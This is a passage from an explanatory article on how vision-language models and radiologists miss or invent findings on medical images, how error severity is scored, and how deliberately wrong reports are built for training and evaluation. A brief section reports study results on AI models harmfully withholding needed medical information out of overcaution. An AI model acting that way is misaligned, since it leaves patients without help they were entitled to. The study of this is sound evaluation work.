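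Qwen3-VL-32B was one of three systems that clearly used the image when given both inputs. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often after either swap, so the changes had little to do with the disease. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to everything.

Ordinary accuracy can conceal this. MedGemma-27B-text, which received only the questions, scored 55.3% overall, beating Mistral-Small-4-119B and LLaVA-Med-7B. It scored 91.8% on a set of questions where the finding was always present, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On questions that needed the image, Gemma-4-26B, the best system given both the question and the image, beat the text-only model by 10.4 percentage points in *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on cases with and without the finding.

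Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that radiologists had marked as diseased. Given both inputs, the three systems that used the image changed only 18–34% of their correct answers. Some diseases leave signs in more than one place, which could justify keeping an answer, but the systems still changed only 13–38% of their correct answers when radiologists had marked a single region. All the systems are downloadable models, and they scored 50–73% on a balanced set of 200 cases, compared with 86% and 82% for two radiologists.

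*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) uses a similar method, with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon as reference models. Its test removes the abnormality from the image and measures how often a model still reports it. Other edits leave the abnormality in place, to check whether editing alone changes the answers. The same technique could provide the missing test of satisfaction of search, by erasing the invented patient's pneumonia and checking whether the model reports the nodule more often.

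Without usable evidence from the image, a model may miss findings or invent them. According to *ReportQA* (2026), models that write a whole report without an image tend to call most things normal, while models that answer direct questions lean slightly towards "yes". This is probably because real reports contain many routine statements about normal anatomy, whereas questions usually name a disease. By contrast, when Lotfinia and colleagues showed the three image-using systems random noise or a photograph of a cat, the systems answered "no" to every question about whether a disease was present. Gemma-4-26B often replied, correctly, that there was no chest. The direction of the bias evidently varies with the model and the input.

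A model can also rely less on the image partway through a report. *CWCD* (2026) describes a marked fall in attention to the image as a model writes, while the words already written gain influence. "Attention" here means numerical weights inside the model, and a low weight does not prove that the model ignored something. If the weights do reflect how much the model uses the image, it is more likely to miss a nodule that belongs near the end of the report. Kim and Mansfield's radiologists also missed findings at the ends of CT and MRI series, but for the model the relevant position is in the text.

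### Habits from the training data

Models learn how often findings occur in the reports used to train them. In *HalluCXR*, the findings that models invented most were common ones, such as cloudy areas in the lung (30%) and fluid around it (28%). They missed 75% of fractures and 71% of cases of *pneumothorax*, or air around the lung, though only 18 of the 856 images showed a fracture and 21 a pneumothorax. *HalluCXR* attributes this pattern to how often each finding appears in the training data. That is plausible, but rarity may not be the whole explanation, because fractures and pneumothorax can also be faint.

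People also miss rare findings more often than common ones, but their reasons only partly match the model's. A radiologist's performance seems to depend on how often abnormalities have turned up in recent work. A model that receives each scan in a separate request has no access to its recent work, so putting the invented patient's radiograph in a mostly normal batch would not change its answer. Its bias against rare findings comes from training.

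Models also learn which things appear together. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that wrongly reported a pneumothorax and cited a chest drain as its evidence. Doctors use drains to treat pneumothorax, so the two often appear in the same image. A radiologist who saw the drain would have reason to look for a pneumothorax, but the drain doesn't show that one is still there.

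Radiologists' misses are another source of model misses. When a radiologist overlooks a faint nodule, the image enters the training data with a report that does not mention it. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on such reports learn to under-report findings. The radiologist may have missed the nodule because they were tired or looking elsewhere, while the model omits it because it has learned that reports usually leave out faint nodules.

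### Do people and models fail on the same cases?

If people and models miss findings for different reasons, they should often fail on different patients. *DeepRadiologyNet* (2017) made this argument, attributing most radiologists' errors to inattention and saying that automated systems may miss rare diseases but "do not get distracted". The claim about distraction may have been fair for a system with one fixed task, but it is too strong for models that take instructions. In Shin's experiments, models readily left other findings out of their answers when asked about a nodule.

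Some evidence suggests that models and people make different mistakes. In *Deep learning assistance increases the detection sensitivity of radiologists*, a model found 86% of aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in patients with bleeding around the brain, while a neuroradiologist found 91%. Yet the model found eight of the 11 additional aneurysms that the neuroradiologist had missed. The researchers attributed the neuroradiologist's misses to satisfaction of search, although they did not test the cause.

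*Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) compared errors in radiologists' reports with errors in AI-written reports on the same radiographs. In one collection 73% of the cases with errors had them in only one of the two reports, and in another 79% did. This sounds like strong evidence of different weaknesses, but coincidence alone can produce such figures. Suppose a radiologist and a model each make an error in a share p of cases, independently of each other. Both are wrong in p² of cases and at least one is wrong in 2p − p², so the share of faulty cases in which both are wrong is

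p / (2 − p)

If radiologists and models each make errors in 43% of reports, and their errors are independent, about 27% of the cases with any error would have one in both reports, leaving 73% with an error in only one. If each error rate is 20%, the overlap expected by chance is 11%, so an overlap of 27% would mean that radiologists and models tend to make errors on the same patients. The 73% figure is therefore hard to interpret without both error rates.

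There is also direct evidence that models and people find some of the same images difficult, though it comes from photographs of skin. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) selected images that several image-classifying networks had all got wrong. Human experts' agreement with the correct diagnosis, measured by kappa, was 0.08 on these images, compared with 0.61 on a control group. Some images probably don't contain enough information for anyone to diagnose correctly, and errors on those can be explained without referring to attention or training.

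Models also differ from one another. In another of Wick's experiments, models had to say whether a display of vertical bars contained a tilted one, which people find easy. Claude Opus 4.8 reported a tilted bar in 49 of the 100 displays that had none, while GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. A "machine" pattern of errors is therefore about as imprecise an idea as a "human" one, and developers would do better to measure each model.

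### One omission, several repairs

A developer who knows only that a model left a nodule out of its report doesn't know what to fix. If the model reports the nodule when asked to list every finding, it doesn't need better image training to correct this error. The developer can broaden the instruction or add an open-ended second check, much like a second radiologist's review.

Another remedy that makes sense for people is committing to an answer before seeing anyone else's. The Claude models in Roy and colleagues' audit did this, and most of them still changed their answers to agree with a claim attributed to a radiologist. Adding an instruction to check the tool's findings against the image reduced the share of answers Haiku changed from 83% to 50%, but the study was too small to show how reliably this works.

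Asking a model to look again won't help much if its answer never depended on the image, so training has to make it use the image. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026) tries to do this by removing all sentences about normal anatomy from the training reports. A language model can predict many of those sentences without using the scan, so they teach it little about the scan. The model's F1, a score lowered by both missed and invented findings, rose from 0.304 to 0.427 when only abnormal findings were left in the reports. Some of that gain may come from the change in what the model had to write.

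If the training reports omit findings, training on more such reports will reinforce the model's tendency to omit them. Kobayashi and colleagues instead edit a model's answers to make pairs in which one answer mentions a finding and the other omits it. They then train the model to prefer the answer that mentions the finding when the image supports it. Their models detected more findings, including some missing from the original reports.

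The condition "when the image supports it" is important. Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer the invented patient's full report to a copy that omits the nodule, and does the same for thousands of other patients with nodules. The model could do well by mentioning a nodule every time, while barely using the image. Adding copies of the radiographs with the nodules erased would expose that shortcut, because the report that omits the nodule is correct for those images.

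## Which errors do the most harm to patients?

Kim and Mansfield classified only one of their 1,269 error labels as poor communication. Yet Siegal, Stratchko and DeRoo (2017), in *The role of radiology in diagnostic error*, found communication failures in 23% of the malpractice cases for which radiology was mainly responsible. In one case, a radiologist noticed a small lung nodule on a study for rib pain and recommended follow-up, but didn't tick the box for an abnormal result. The patient's doctor never heard about it. Three years later the patient had lung cancer with a poor prognosis.

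Developers deciding which errors to train or test a model against first should consider how badly each error hurts the patient and how likely somebody is to catch it in time, as well as how common it is.

### Scoring a colleague's report

RADPEER is a peer-review programme run by the American College of Radiology (ACR). Radiologists often look at a patient's earlier scans when they read a new one, and they can score the earlier reports at the same time. The definitions below come from ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* and the examples from ACR's *RADPEER User Instructions*.

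| Score | Should the first reader have got it right? | Likely to matter clinically? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report | | |
| 2a | Not ordinarily | No | An old, healed fracture visible on one view |
| 2b | Not ordinarily | Yes | A subtle early lung cancer on a chest CT, seen in retrospect |
| 3a | Most of the time | No | A 3 cm thyroid mass on a chest CT |
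| 3b | Most of the time | Yes | A 2 cm breast mass on a chest CT |

The number reflects how excusable the mistake was, and the letter reflects its importance. Last year's report on the invented patient described the lungs as clear, missing a nodule. That error would probably score 3b, because most radiologists would have reported the nodule and it could be cancer. Missing a nodule that was harder to see might score 2b, even though the patient would be no better off.

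The two grades are easy to confuse. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* used an older version of the scale, in which scores from 2 to 4 showed how obvious the mistake was. To compare its results with other studies, it grouped scores of 3 and 4 as "clinically significant" discrepancies. But an obvious mistake can be harmless, as the thyroid example shows.

Reviewers also disagree a great deal about the scores. For *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 radiologists scored the same 25 cases. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.11, which rose only to 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scale to two grades. In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there was any discrepancy. The cases came from a file of known discrepancies, so they were probably more contentious than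 everyday reports. ACR is preparing a replacement, RADPEER QI, which its *RADPEER* page describes as combining peer review with learning from cases.

### Significant and insignificant errors

Evaluations of AI-written reports often sort errors into two grades, clinically significant and insignificant. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as significant if it may affect the patient's care or the radiologist would need to tell the treating doctor about it. An insignificant error needs correcting but doesn't change how the doctor manages the patient. Some evaluations leave the distinction to the judge. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* shows that the prompt for GREEN, an AI-based scoring method, requires a count of each kind of error but defines neither.

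Radiologists agree more on whether an error exists than on whether it matters. In *RadMatch*'s test set of CT reports, the agreement between two radiologists was 0.69 for the total number of errors and 0.40 for the number of significant ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had intended every planted error to be significant, but the radiologists rated as significant only 29% of the errors they found.

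They also rated 71% of the invented findings insignificant, the same share as for all errors. In these reports, invented findings were about as serious as the average error.

A *severity weight* is a number for how much one error counts relative to others, so it allows more than two grades. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) gives each abnormal finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it is not urgent but should change the patient's care, 0.25 if it is worth recording but needs no action, and 0 if it is harmless and expected. The weight can depend on the patient. For example, calcium in the wall of the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

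A correctly reported finding earns its full weight w. If the report gets an important detail wrong, the finding earns only

w × w / (w + E)

where E is 0.5 for each such detail. The score is the total earned, minus the weights of any invented findings, divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference report. (A different formula applies if the result would be negative.)

The invented patient's pneumonia and nodule each have a weight of 0.5, so a perfect report scores 1. Leaving out the nodule lowers the score to 0.5. Putting the nodule in the wrong lung reduces its contribution to 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25, so the report scores 0.75. Adding a second nodule that doesn't exist lowers the score to 0.5, the same as missing the real one.

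Baharoon and colleagues found that weighted error counts generally matched radiologists' counts of significant errors a little better than unweighted counts did. This is evidence that the weights reflect radiologists' opinions, but it doesn't establish that missing a nodule harms patients exactly as much as reporting one that isn't there.

### What malpractice cases record

Malpractice files show what happened to the patient, which a peer reviewer can only predict. Siegal and colleagues used a database of 29,777 cases from CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's medical institutions. Patients or their families had brought the cases between 2010 and 2014, and clinicians had fully coded them. Radiology was mainly responsible in 1,325 cases (4.4%) and contributed to another 724.

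Of the 1,325 cases, 42% involved severe injuries, including 235 deaths. Nearly 60% involved an alleged diagnostic failure, 22% procedures, 7% equipment, and 6% falls and other safety problems. Siegal and colleagues report that 48% involved a misinterpreted scan, but it is unclear whether this means 48% of all cases or only of the diagnostic ones. They count missed findings as misinterpretations, so the figure doesn't separate perceptual errors from interpretive ones. The most frequently missed diagnoses were cancers, especially of the breast and lung, followed by fractures.

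*Errors in Radiology* reports that under-reading, or missing a finding, accounts for 66.7% of liability claims. In Kim and Mansfield's hospital file, it accounts for 42% of error labels and appears in 82% of examinations. If each claim has one cause, the 82% is the fairer comparison, and under-reading looks slightly less common in claims than in the file. Comparison with the 42% would instead suggest that under-reading is especially likely to end in a claim.

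#### Why claims are a poor guide to harm

A lawsuit usually needs an injury that the patient knows about and can blame on somebody. Errors that hurt nobody rarely lead to lawsuits, so the 42% measures the severity of injuries in lawsuits, not the severity of the average error.

Lawsuits also favour missed abnormalities over faulty reasoning, because an abnormality on a film is easier to show to a jury. Brady quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

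The mix of claims depends on the country and on how researchers count them. In the 1,054 Finnish claims examined in *Investigating errors in medical imaging*, delayed diagnosis was the reason for 38% and infections or complications for 34%. Mammography accounted for 30% of the claims. *Malpractice in Radiology* quotes US rates of 14.83 claims per 1,000 radiologist-years for errors of diagnosis and about 1.1 for errors of communication. Communication errors contributed to a much larger share of Siegal's cases, 23%, probably because CRICO's coders can record several contributing factors for one case.

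Another approach is to look back at the old scans of patients who have a dangerous disease. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* (Hoogenboom, Engels and colleagues, 2022) does this for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients within five years. It covers scans taken in the three years before diagnosis. A reviewer found discrepancies in 27 of 48 CT reports and 15 of 21 MRI reports. Under-reading, which means missing a finding, accounted for 57% of the errors on CT and 45% on MRI, so it was the largest class of error here too.

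Five-year survival is 71–84% for patients with a localized pancreatic tumour under 1 cm, compared with 9% overall. But half of the masses that reviewers suspected on the old CTs measured 21 mm or more, so finding them would not necessarily have given patients those odds. Since everyone whose report was scored had cancer, this method gives almost no information about the harm from overcalls.

### The cost of a false alarm

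Overcalls can cause serious injuries. In one of RADPEER's examples of a 3b error, a radiologist mistook a skin fold on a newborn's radiograph for air around the lung, and doctors then put a tube into the baby's chest. In a different example, scored 2b, a woman was recalled for more imaging because of harmless-looking early calcium deposits in blood vessels on a screening mammogram. A 2b score means the mistake is understandable but likely to be clinically significant.

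In screening, false alarms can do a lot of harm in total even if each does little, because nearly everyone screened is healthy. Suppose four of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and a radiologist reads their mammograms with Garland's error rates of 30% for misses and 2% for false alarms. The radiologist would miss about 1.2 cancers and recall about 20 healthy women. A missed cancer would have to do about 17 times as much harm as a false alarm for misses and false alarms to do equal harm overall. It may well do more, since a recall often means only another scan, while a missed cancer can be fatal. But if many of the recalled women go on to have biopsies, it is less clear that misses do more harm overall.

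### Omissions and false statements by AI

The most detailed evidence on harm from medical AI concerns written advice, not scans. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 cases in which a general doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a nine-point scale. Leaving out a top-rated action is a severe error of omission, and recommending a bottom-rated one is a severe error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three raters agreed.

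Advice from the tested systems could have caused severe harm in 2.9–24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

The scoring partly favours this result because an AI grader often counted an action as omitted when the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor might reasonably leave to someone else. The finding still matters because a doctor can't tell from a confident answer that something is missing.

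*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored omission and commission separately and also found more harm from omission. Claude Opus averaged 0.79 for omission and 0.16 for commission, and GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 and 0.09. The omission scale runs to 4 and the commission scale to 3, but that difference is too small to explain the gaps. The choice of scenarios can explain more, because Gringras wrote most of them so that an overcautious model would withhold something the patient needed.

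For people building tests, the more useful result is that a simpler AI judge gave a score of zero to 477 (87%) of the 551 answers that a detailed, physician-written protocol scored as harmful omissions. Two doctors using the same scoring rules as the judge agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras therefore attributes the error to the rules, which were lenient on refusals that sent the patient to somebody else. A better judge would make the same mistake if it used the same rules.

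There is less evidence on whether omissions also cause most of the severe harm when models read scans, and it is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues had nine radiologists assess AI-written and original reports on 561 chest radiograph studies. The radiologists found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI's reports and 3.0% of the originals. The AI's reports left out at least one finding or device more often than the originals did (12.7% compared with 8.0%), while mistakes within a sentence were almost equally common (12.3% and 11.0%). So the AI's extra errors were mostly omissions, but the figures for omissions and within-sentence mistakes include trivial errors as well as critical ones.

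On CT, false statements are a bigger problem. *RadMatch* compared AI-written reports with a fixed report that calls everything normal, and so never includes a false disease. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the AI's reports contained more significant errors than the fixed one. The models reported at most 38% of the significant findings and added 0.4 to 3.2 unsupported significant findings per report. One model, Merlin, mentioned a hysterectomy in 86% of its reports on patients whose reference report described a prostate. The result for written advice therefore shouldn't be applied to models that read scans.

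### Will the supervising doctor notice?

An error does little harm if a doctor corrects it in time, but wrong advice makes doctors worse at spotting errors. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received advice on chest radiographs. People wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Doctors were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it had, much like the radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment.

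Doctors also ignore good advice. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans, some with help from GPT-5.4. Those who had help often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's own answers.

None of these results shows how often each class of error is caught. A false statement at least gives the doctor something to check, but a doctor who reads only the report can't discover an omission. Even another scan may not help, as radiologists missed the diagnosis again in 30% of Kim and Mansfield's cases. A doctor can more easily spot a wrong side if the report contradicts itself, and a chest CT to follow up the invented patient's nodule would show both lungs anyway. A surgeon relying on a report that gives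 the wrong side throughout may have no warning.

### Ranking three errors

To combine the three quantities, multiply them:

harm score = frequency × severity × chance of escaping notice

The frequencies and chances below are invented. The severity weights are from Wu and colleagues, who use 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. They chose these weights because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of the models. The weights are not based on measurements of how much worse severe harm is than mild harm.

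| Error | Reports affected, per 1,000 | Severity weight | Chance of escaping notice | Harm score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed nodule | 20 | 24 | 0.6 | 288 |
| Wrong side | 4 | 24 | 0.5 | 48 |
| Invented earlier scan | 50 | 1 | 0.8 | 40 |

The invented scan is the most frequent error but ranks last. Its weight of 1 is based on the assumption that a false comparison usually makes no difference to treatment. If doctors who read that a pneumonia is shrinking often continue with an antibiotic that isn't working, the harm would be moderate and the weight would be 8. That would raise the score to 320 and move the invented scan from last place to first, even though the model's errors haven't changed.

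It ranks first at any weight above 7.2. A developer who can't justify an exact weight may still be able to judge whether the weight should be above 7.2.

A single weight may also be too crude for this class. Suppose that five of the 50 invented comparisons say a nodule has not changed for years, so the doctor cancels the CT scan and a cancer goes untreated. If those five each get a weight of 24 and the other 45 get a weight of 1, the class scores 165, of which 120 comes from the five false reassurances. A developer would do better to count those five separately.

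## How are deliberately wrong reports built from a class of error?

A developer who decides that missed nodules do the most harm needs many reports with a missed nodule. According to *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), hospitals rarely label the errors in their reports. Developers therefore usually take a report they believe is correct and have a language model add a mistake to it.

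### Twelve types of edit

*ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method behind ReXErr-V1, the set of chest radiograph reports with planted errors. Rao and colleagues worked with three board-certified radiologists to choose 12 types of error. They found typical AI mistakes in a recent model's reports that radiologists had marked up, and asked the radiologists about human mistakes.

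| Group | Types of error |
| --- | --- |
| Content | Add a medical device, add a false finding, deny a real finding |
| Context-dependent | Change a device's name, a device's position, a severity, a location or a measurement |
| Language | Repeat a sentence, contradict a sentence, swap in a word that sounds the same, add a typing error |

The method works in four steps:

1. A program searches the report for keywords and gives it up to four tags: device, measurement, location and severity.
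2. The program picks one type of error from each group. The tags limit the choice in the context-dependent group, because a report without a measurement can't have its measurement changed.
3. GPT-4o receives the report and instructions for the three chosen types, and rewrites it.
4. Another model, Llama 3.1, labels each sentence of the new report as correct, wrong or neutral. Neutral sentences refer to earlier scans or reports, which nobody can check from the new report alone.

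Within the content and language groups, every type is equally likely. In the context-dependent group, the program favours rare tags. If a share f of reports has a tag, the tag's weight is

w = 1 / f

Suppose 80% of reports mention a location and 40% mention a severity. The weights are 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 for location and 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 for severity. Dividing each by their sum, 3.75, gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, so in a report with both tags the program changes the severity twice as often as the location.

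The device tag is a special case because it has two types of error, name and position. If the rarer tag in the example were device, the chance of each device error would be

(2/3) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 0.4

That leaves 0.2 for a changed location, so the program would alter a device in 80% of the reports that have both tags.

The weights don't make all edits equally common, because many reports lack the details that the rarer edits change. If the location and severity tags occur independently, 48% of reports have only the location tag, 8% have only the severity tag and 32% have both. In that case, the program changes a location in about 59% of reports and a severity in about 29%. In Rao and colleagues' training set, 38% of reports had a changed location and 6% had a changed measurement.

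ReXErr is an awkward source of targeted negatives. None of its 12 error types deletes a finding. The closest one replaces it with a denial, such as "no nodule", whereas a radiologist who overlooks a nodule may write nothing about it. Half of the reports contain a typing error or a sound-alike word, which is not a mistake in reading the scan. A report with "three errors" has three types of error but can contain more than three mistakes, because the instructions tell GPT-4o to put a mistake in every sentence if it can. One published example has five altered sentences.

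### One error at a time

*CorBenchX* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) objects that ReXErr unrealistically puts exactly three errors in each report, leaves out confusion between left and right, and can make edits that contradict each other.

Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, ran two models over 55,339 real reports. In 606 of them, or 1.1%, both models flagged an error and agreed on its type. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of the 606 and agreed that 99 contained the flagged error. That suggests roughly one report in 200 has a mistake of the kinds they looked for, though the models must have missed some.

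The complaint about left and right is only partly fair. ReXErr does contain such edits, since its instruction for changing a location gives "right" to "left" as an example. But it doesn't label them separately, so a developer who wants only laterality errors would have to pick them out.

Some of the contradictions are deliberate, since contradicting a sentence is one of the 12 types of error. Others are accidents, a problem that Rao and colleagues acknowledge. In one, a breathing tube ends 4.3 millimetres above the fork of the windpipe in the findings but 4.3 centimetres above it in the impression.

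Zou and colleagues built their own set from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest radiographs and reports from a Boston hospital. They had the model DeepSeek-R1 put one error into each of 24,146 reports and two or three into each of another 2,180. Human annotators inspected every report, scripts checked that each had the intended number of edits, and the annotators then reviewed the set again.

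| Type of error in CorBenchX | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side confusion | 7,615 | 26% |
| Spelling error | 7,119 | 24% |
| Insertion of wrong words | 6,935 | 24% |
| Omission | 6,267 | 21% |
| Other, such as wrong units | 1,512 | 5% |

This mix isn't realistic either. Side confusion makes up a quarter of the errors, although radiologists very rarely name the wrong side. I don't think that is a flaw in training data, because a model needs enough examples of a rare and dangerous mistake to learn from. A better reason to use CorBenchX is that most of its reports contain a single error. When only that error separates a bad report from a good one, a model learning to prefer the good one has fewer unrelated differences to learn from.

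*RadReason* (2025) describes a compromise for training a model that scores reports. GPT-4 wrote some reports with zero or one error, some with two or three, and some with four or more.

Sun and colleagues also used GPT-4 to write 828 pairs of invented reports, one correct and one with errors, and to make faulty copies of 307 real reports from MIMIC-CXR. The errors are of four types. In a negation error, the impression denies what the findings state, or the reverse. A left/right error names the wrong side. A transcription error imitates faulty speech recognition, such as "chloral effusion" for "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). An "interval change" normally means a change since an earlier scan, but Sun and colleagues use the term for any altered key detail, such as pneumonia in one lung becoming pneumonia in both.

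A radiologist and a trainee checked 198 of the invented reports to see whether GPT-4 had made the error it was supposed to make.

| Type of error | Reports in the set | Reports checked | Intended error present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left/right | 326 | 66 | 95% |
| Transcription | 678 | 70 | 83% |
| Negation | 398 | 48 | 63% |
| Interval change | 153 | 14 | 57% |

When an attempt to create a negation error failed, the impression usually omitted the finding instead of denying it. A developer who trusted the labels would be training a model to avoid omissions while believing it was learning to avoid contradictions.

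None of these three sets has a class for faulty reasoning. CorBenchX also leaves out mistaken comparisons with earlier scans, an omission Zou and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Five targeted negatives from one patient

A good report on the invented patient might read as follows. (An opacity is a cloudy area.)

> Findings: Patchy opacity in the right lower lobe. A 1 cm nodule in the left upper lobe, also visible a year ago. No fluid around the lungs.
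>
> Impression: Pneumonia in the right lower lobe. Nodule in the left upper lobe; chest CT recommended.

The model has to receive last year's radiograph too, or it would have no basis for "also visible a year ago".

| Class | Extra input | Edit to the good report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under-reading | None | Delete both sentences about the nodule |
| Satisfaction of search | None | Delete both sentences about the nodule |
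| Satisfaction of report | Last year's report, which calls the lungs clear | Replace the nodule in the findings with "The left lung remains clear" and delete it from the impression |
| Laterality error | None | Change "left" to "right" in both sentences about the nodule |
| Faulty reasoning | None | Keep the findings, but end the impression with "Old scar in the left upper lobe; no follow-up needed" |

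The first two rows produce identical text. Editing the report differently wouldn't distinguish them, because the text can't show why the nodule is missing, so the developer has to choose different patients for each class. For plain under-reading, they can use patients whose only abnormality is a nodule. For satisfaction of search, they need patients who also have a more conspicuous finding, such as pneumonia, and they delete the less conspicuous one.

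A developer could sort an existing set in the same way. CorBenchX labels 6,267 omissions without recording what else was wrong with the patient, but it keeps the original reports. The developer could build a rough set for satisfaction of search by selecting the omissions whose original report also describes another abnormality.

Similarly, "The left lung remains clear" is an example of satisfaction of report only if the model has received the old report. Otherwise it is an ordinary false denial.

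To create a laterality error, the developer must change the side in every mention of the nodule. If the nodule is on the left in the findings but on the right in the impression, a model can detect the mistake without using the radiograph. An automatic swap can also produce impossible anatomy, such as a "left middle lobe", because only the right lung has a middle lobe.

Faulty reasoning is the hardest of the five classes to turn into a deliberately wrong report. A second patch of pneumonia would be a poor explanation for the nodule, because the findings show it was there a year ago and pneumonia doesn't normally last that long. An old scar fits the findings so much better that it might be true. The developer needs a later CT or a tissue sample to show that the nodule was not a scar. Until then, the only clear fault in the edited report is that it rules out follow-up too soon.

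### When the "wrong" report is true

The clearest measurements of this problem come from *contrastive training*, in which a model learns to match images with texts. At each step the model receives a batch of, say, 128 radiographs, each with its own text, and learns to give each radiograph a high score with its own text and a low score with the other 127. Training treats those 127 texts as wrong answers, although nobody has checked that they are wrong.

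Many texts are still true when paired with the wrong patient. Suppose eight of ten patients have a normal heart and two have an enlarged one, and each text describes only the heart. Each of the eight texts describing a normal heart is also true of seven other patients, and each of the two describing an enlarged heart is true of one other. So 58 of the 90 mismatched pairs are correct, and the model learns to reject them.

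Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, counted how often training treats a true sentence as wrong for a radiograph. They used 1,000 batches from MIMIC-CXR and automatic labels for 13 findings. In batches of 128, the sentence "No lung opacity" was true of 66.8% of the radiographs for which the training treated it as wrong. The figure was 10.8% for "Lung opacity" and 1.6% for a fracture. The shares were almost the same in batches of 1,024.

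Borrowing another patient's text is a poor way to make a wrong report because the text may also be true of this patient, especially if it says that something is absent. Gao and colleagues therefore treat a text as correct whenever its statements agree with the image's labels. This could miss laterality errors because the 13 labels don't distinguish left from right. A text about fluid around the left lung would count as correct for a patient with fluid around the right one. Gao and colleagues also tried a list of 30 findings that does distinguish the sides.

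Targeted negatives should be true less often, because the developer chooses the false statement. But the developer usually relies on the original report to choose it, and original reports omit some findings. Kobayashi and colleagues had two radiologists review radiographs from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. The table covers only cases where the original report did not mention the finding.

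| Finding | Reports that did not mention it | At least one radiologist saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid around the lung | 81 | 16 (20%) |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue | 213 | 21 (10%) |
| Enlarged heart | 195 | 14 (7%) |

If a developer makes overcalls by adding fluid to reports that don't mention it, the fluid may actually be present in as many as a fifth of those cases, so the added finding would not be an error. The true share may be lower, since fluid counted as present if one radiologist rated it "probably present".

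Last year's report on the invented patient missed the nodule. If a developer added "a nodule in the left upper lobe" to that report to make an overcall, the edit would correct the report instead of introducing an error.

Before deleting a finding from a report, the developer needs a radiologist or a better scan to confirm that it is there, because otherwise the deletion might correct an overcall. Before adding a finding, they need a radiograph on which somebody has looked for it and ruled it out, not just a report that doesn't mention it.

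### When the text gives the answer away

A false report can also be too easy to recognize. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) first tested error-checking models on reports with inserted errors. A model that received only the text, without the image, scored an F1 of 90.5 out of 100, so the edited text must have contained clues.

The most obvious sign of an omission is a shorter report. The good report on the invented patient has 41 words, not counting headings, and deleting the nodule leaves 18. A model trained on thousands of such pairs could learn to prefer longer reports. Something similar may have happened in *CheXalign* (2024), where training on pairs chosen by an automatic score made one model's reports 2.51 times as long.

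Kobayashi and colleagues discard a pair if either version is more than 50% longer or shorter than the answer they started from. The deletion above removes 56% of the words, so they would discard that pair. The limit still allows one version to be three times as long as the other. They also have the same language model write both versions, which makes writing style less useful for telling them apart. If a radiologist wrote every good report and a language model rewrote every bad one, style alone could distinguish them.

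Padding the shorter report with a routine sentence about the bones would even out the length but add a second difference. Cheng and colleagues found a better solution, which is to use each report twice, once as a right answer and once as a wrong one. For nodules, it would look like this:

| | Radiograph with a nodule | Radiograph without a nodule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report mentions the nodule | Right | Wrong (overcall) |
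| Report leaves it out | Wrong (under-reading) | Right |

A model given only the report must give the same answer across each row, so it gets exactly half of the four pairs right. A model given only the radiograph does no better. Cheng and colleagues used real, unedited reports but replaced each radiograph with a list of an image classifier's scores for nine findings. The reports and scores came from different patients, and the team chose them so that only one finding could disagree.

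Even this design left a shortcut. Cheng and colleagues trained a simple program on rough summaries of both inputs, such as whether the report described any abnormality and whether any score was high. The program couldn't match a particular finding to its score, yet it got 75.6% of the pairs right. Its accuracy was 94.0% when the report without the target finding described no other abnormality, and 56.3% when it described one. The invented patient's pneumonia is therefore useful even in examples of plain under-reading, because a model can't succeed just by noticing that a report describes no abnormality.

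A model might also learn to reject any edited report. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) describes a set of 4,000 edited reports that guards against this. The set includes two edited versions of each original report, one with an added clinically significant error and one with a harmless change.

### When the edit fails

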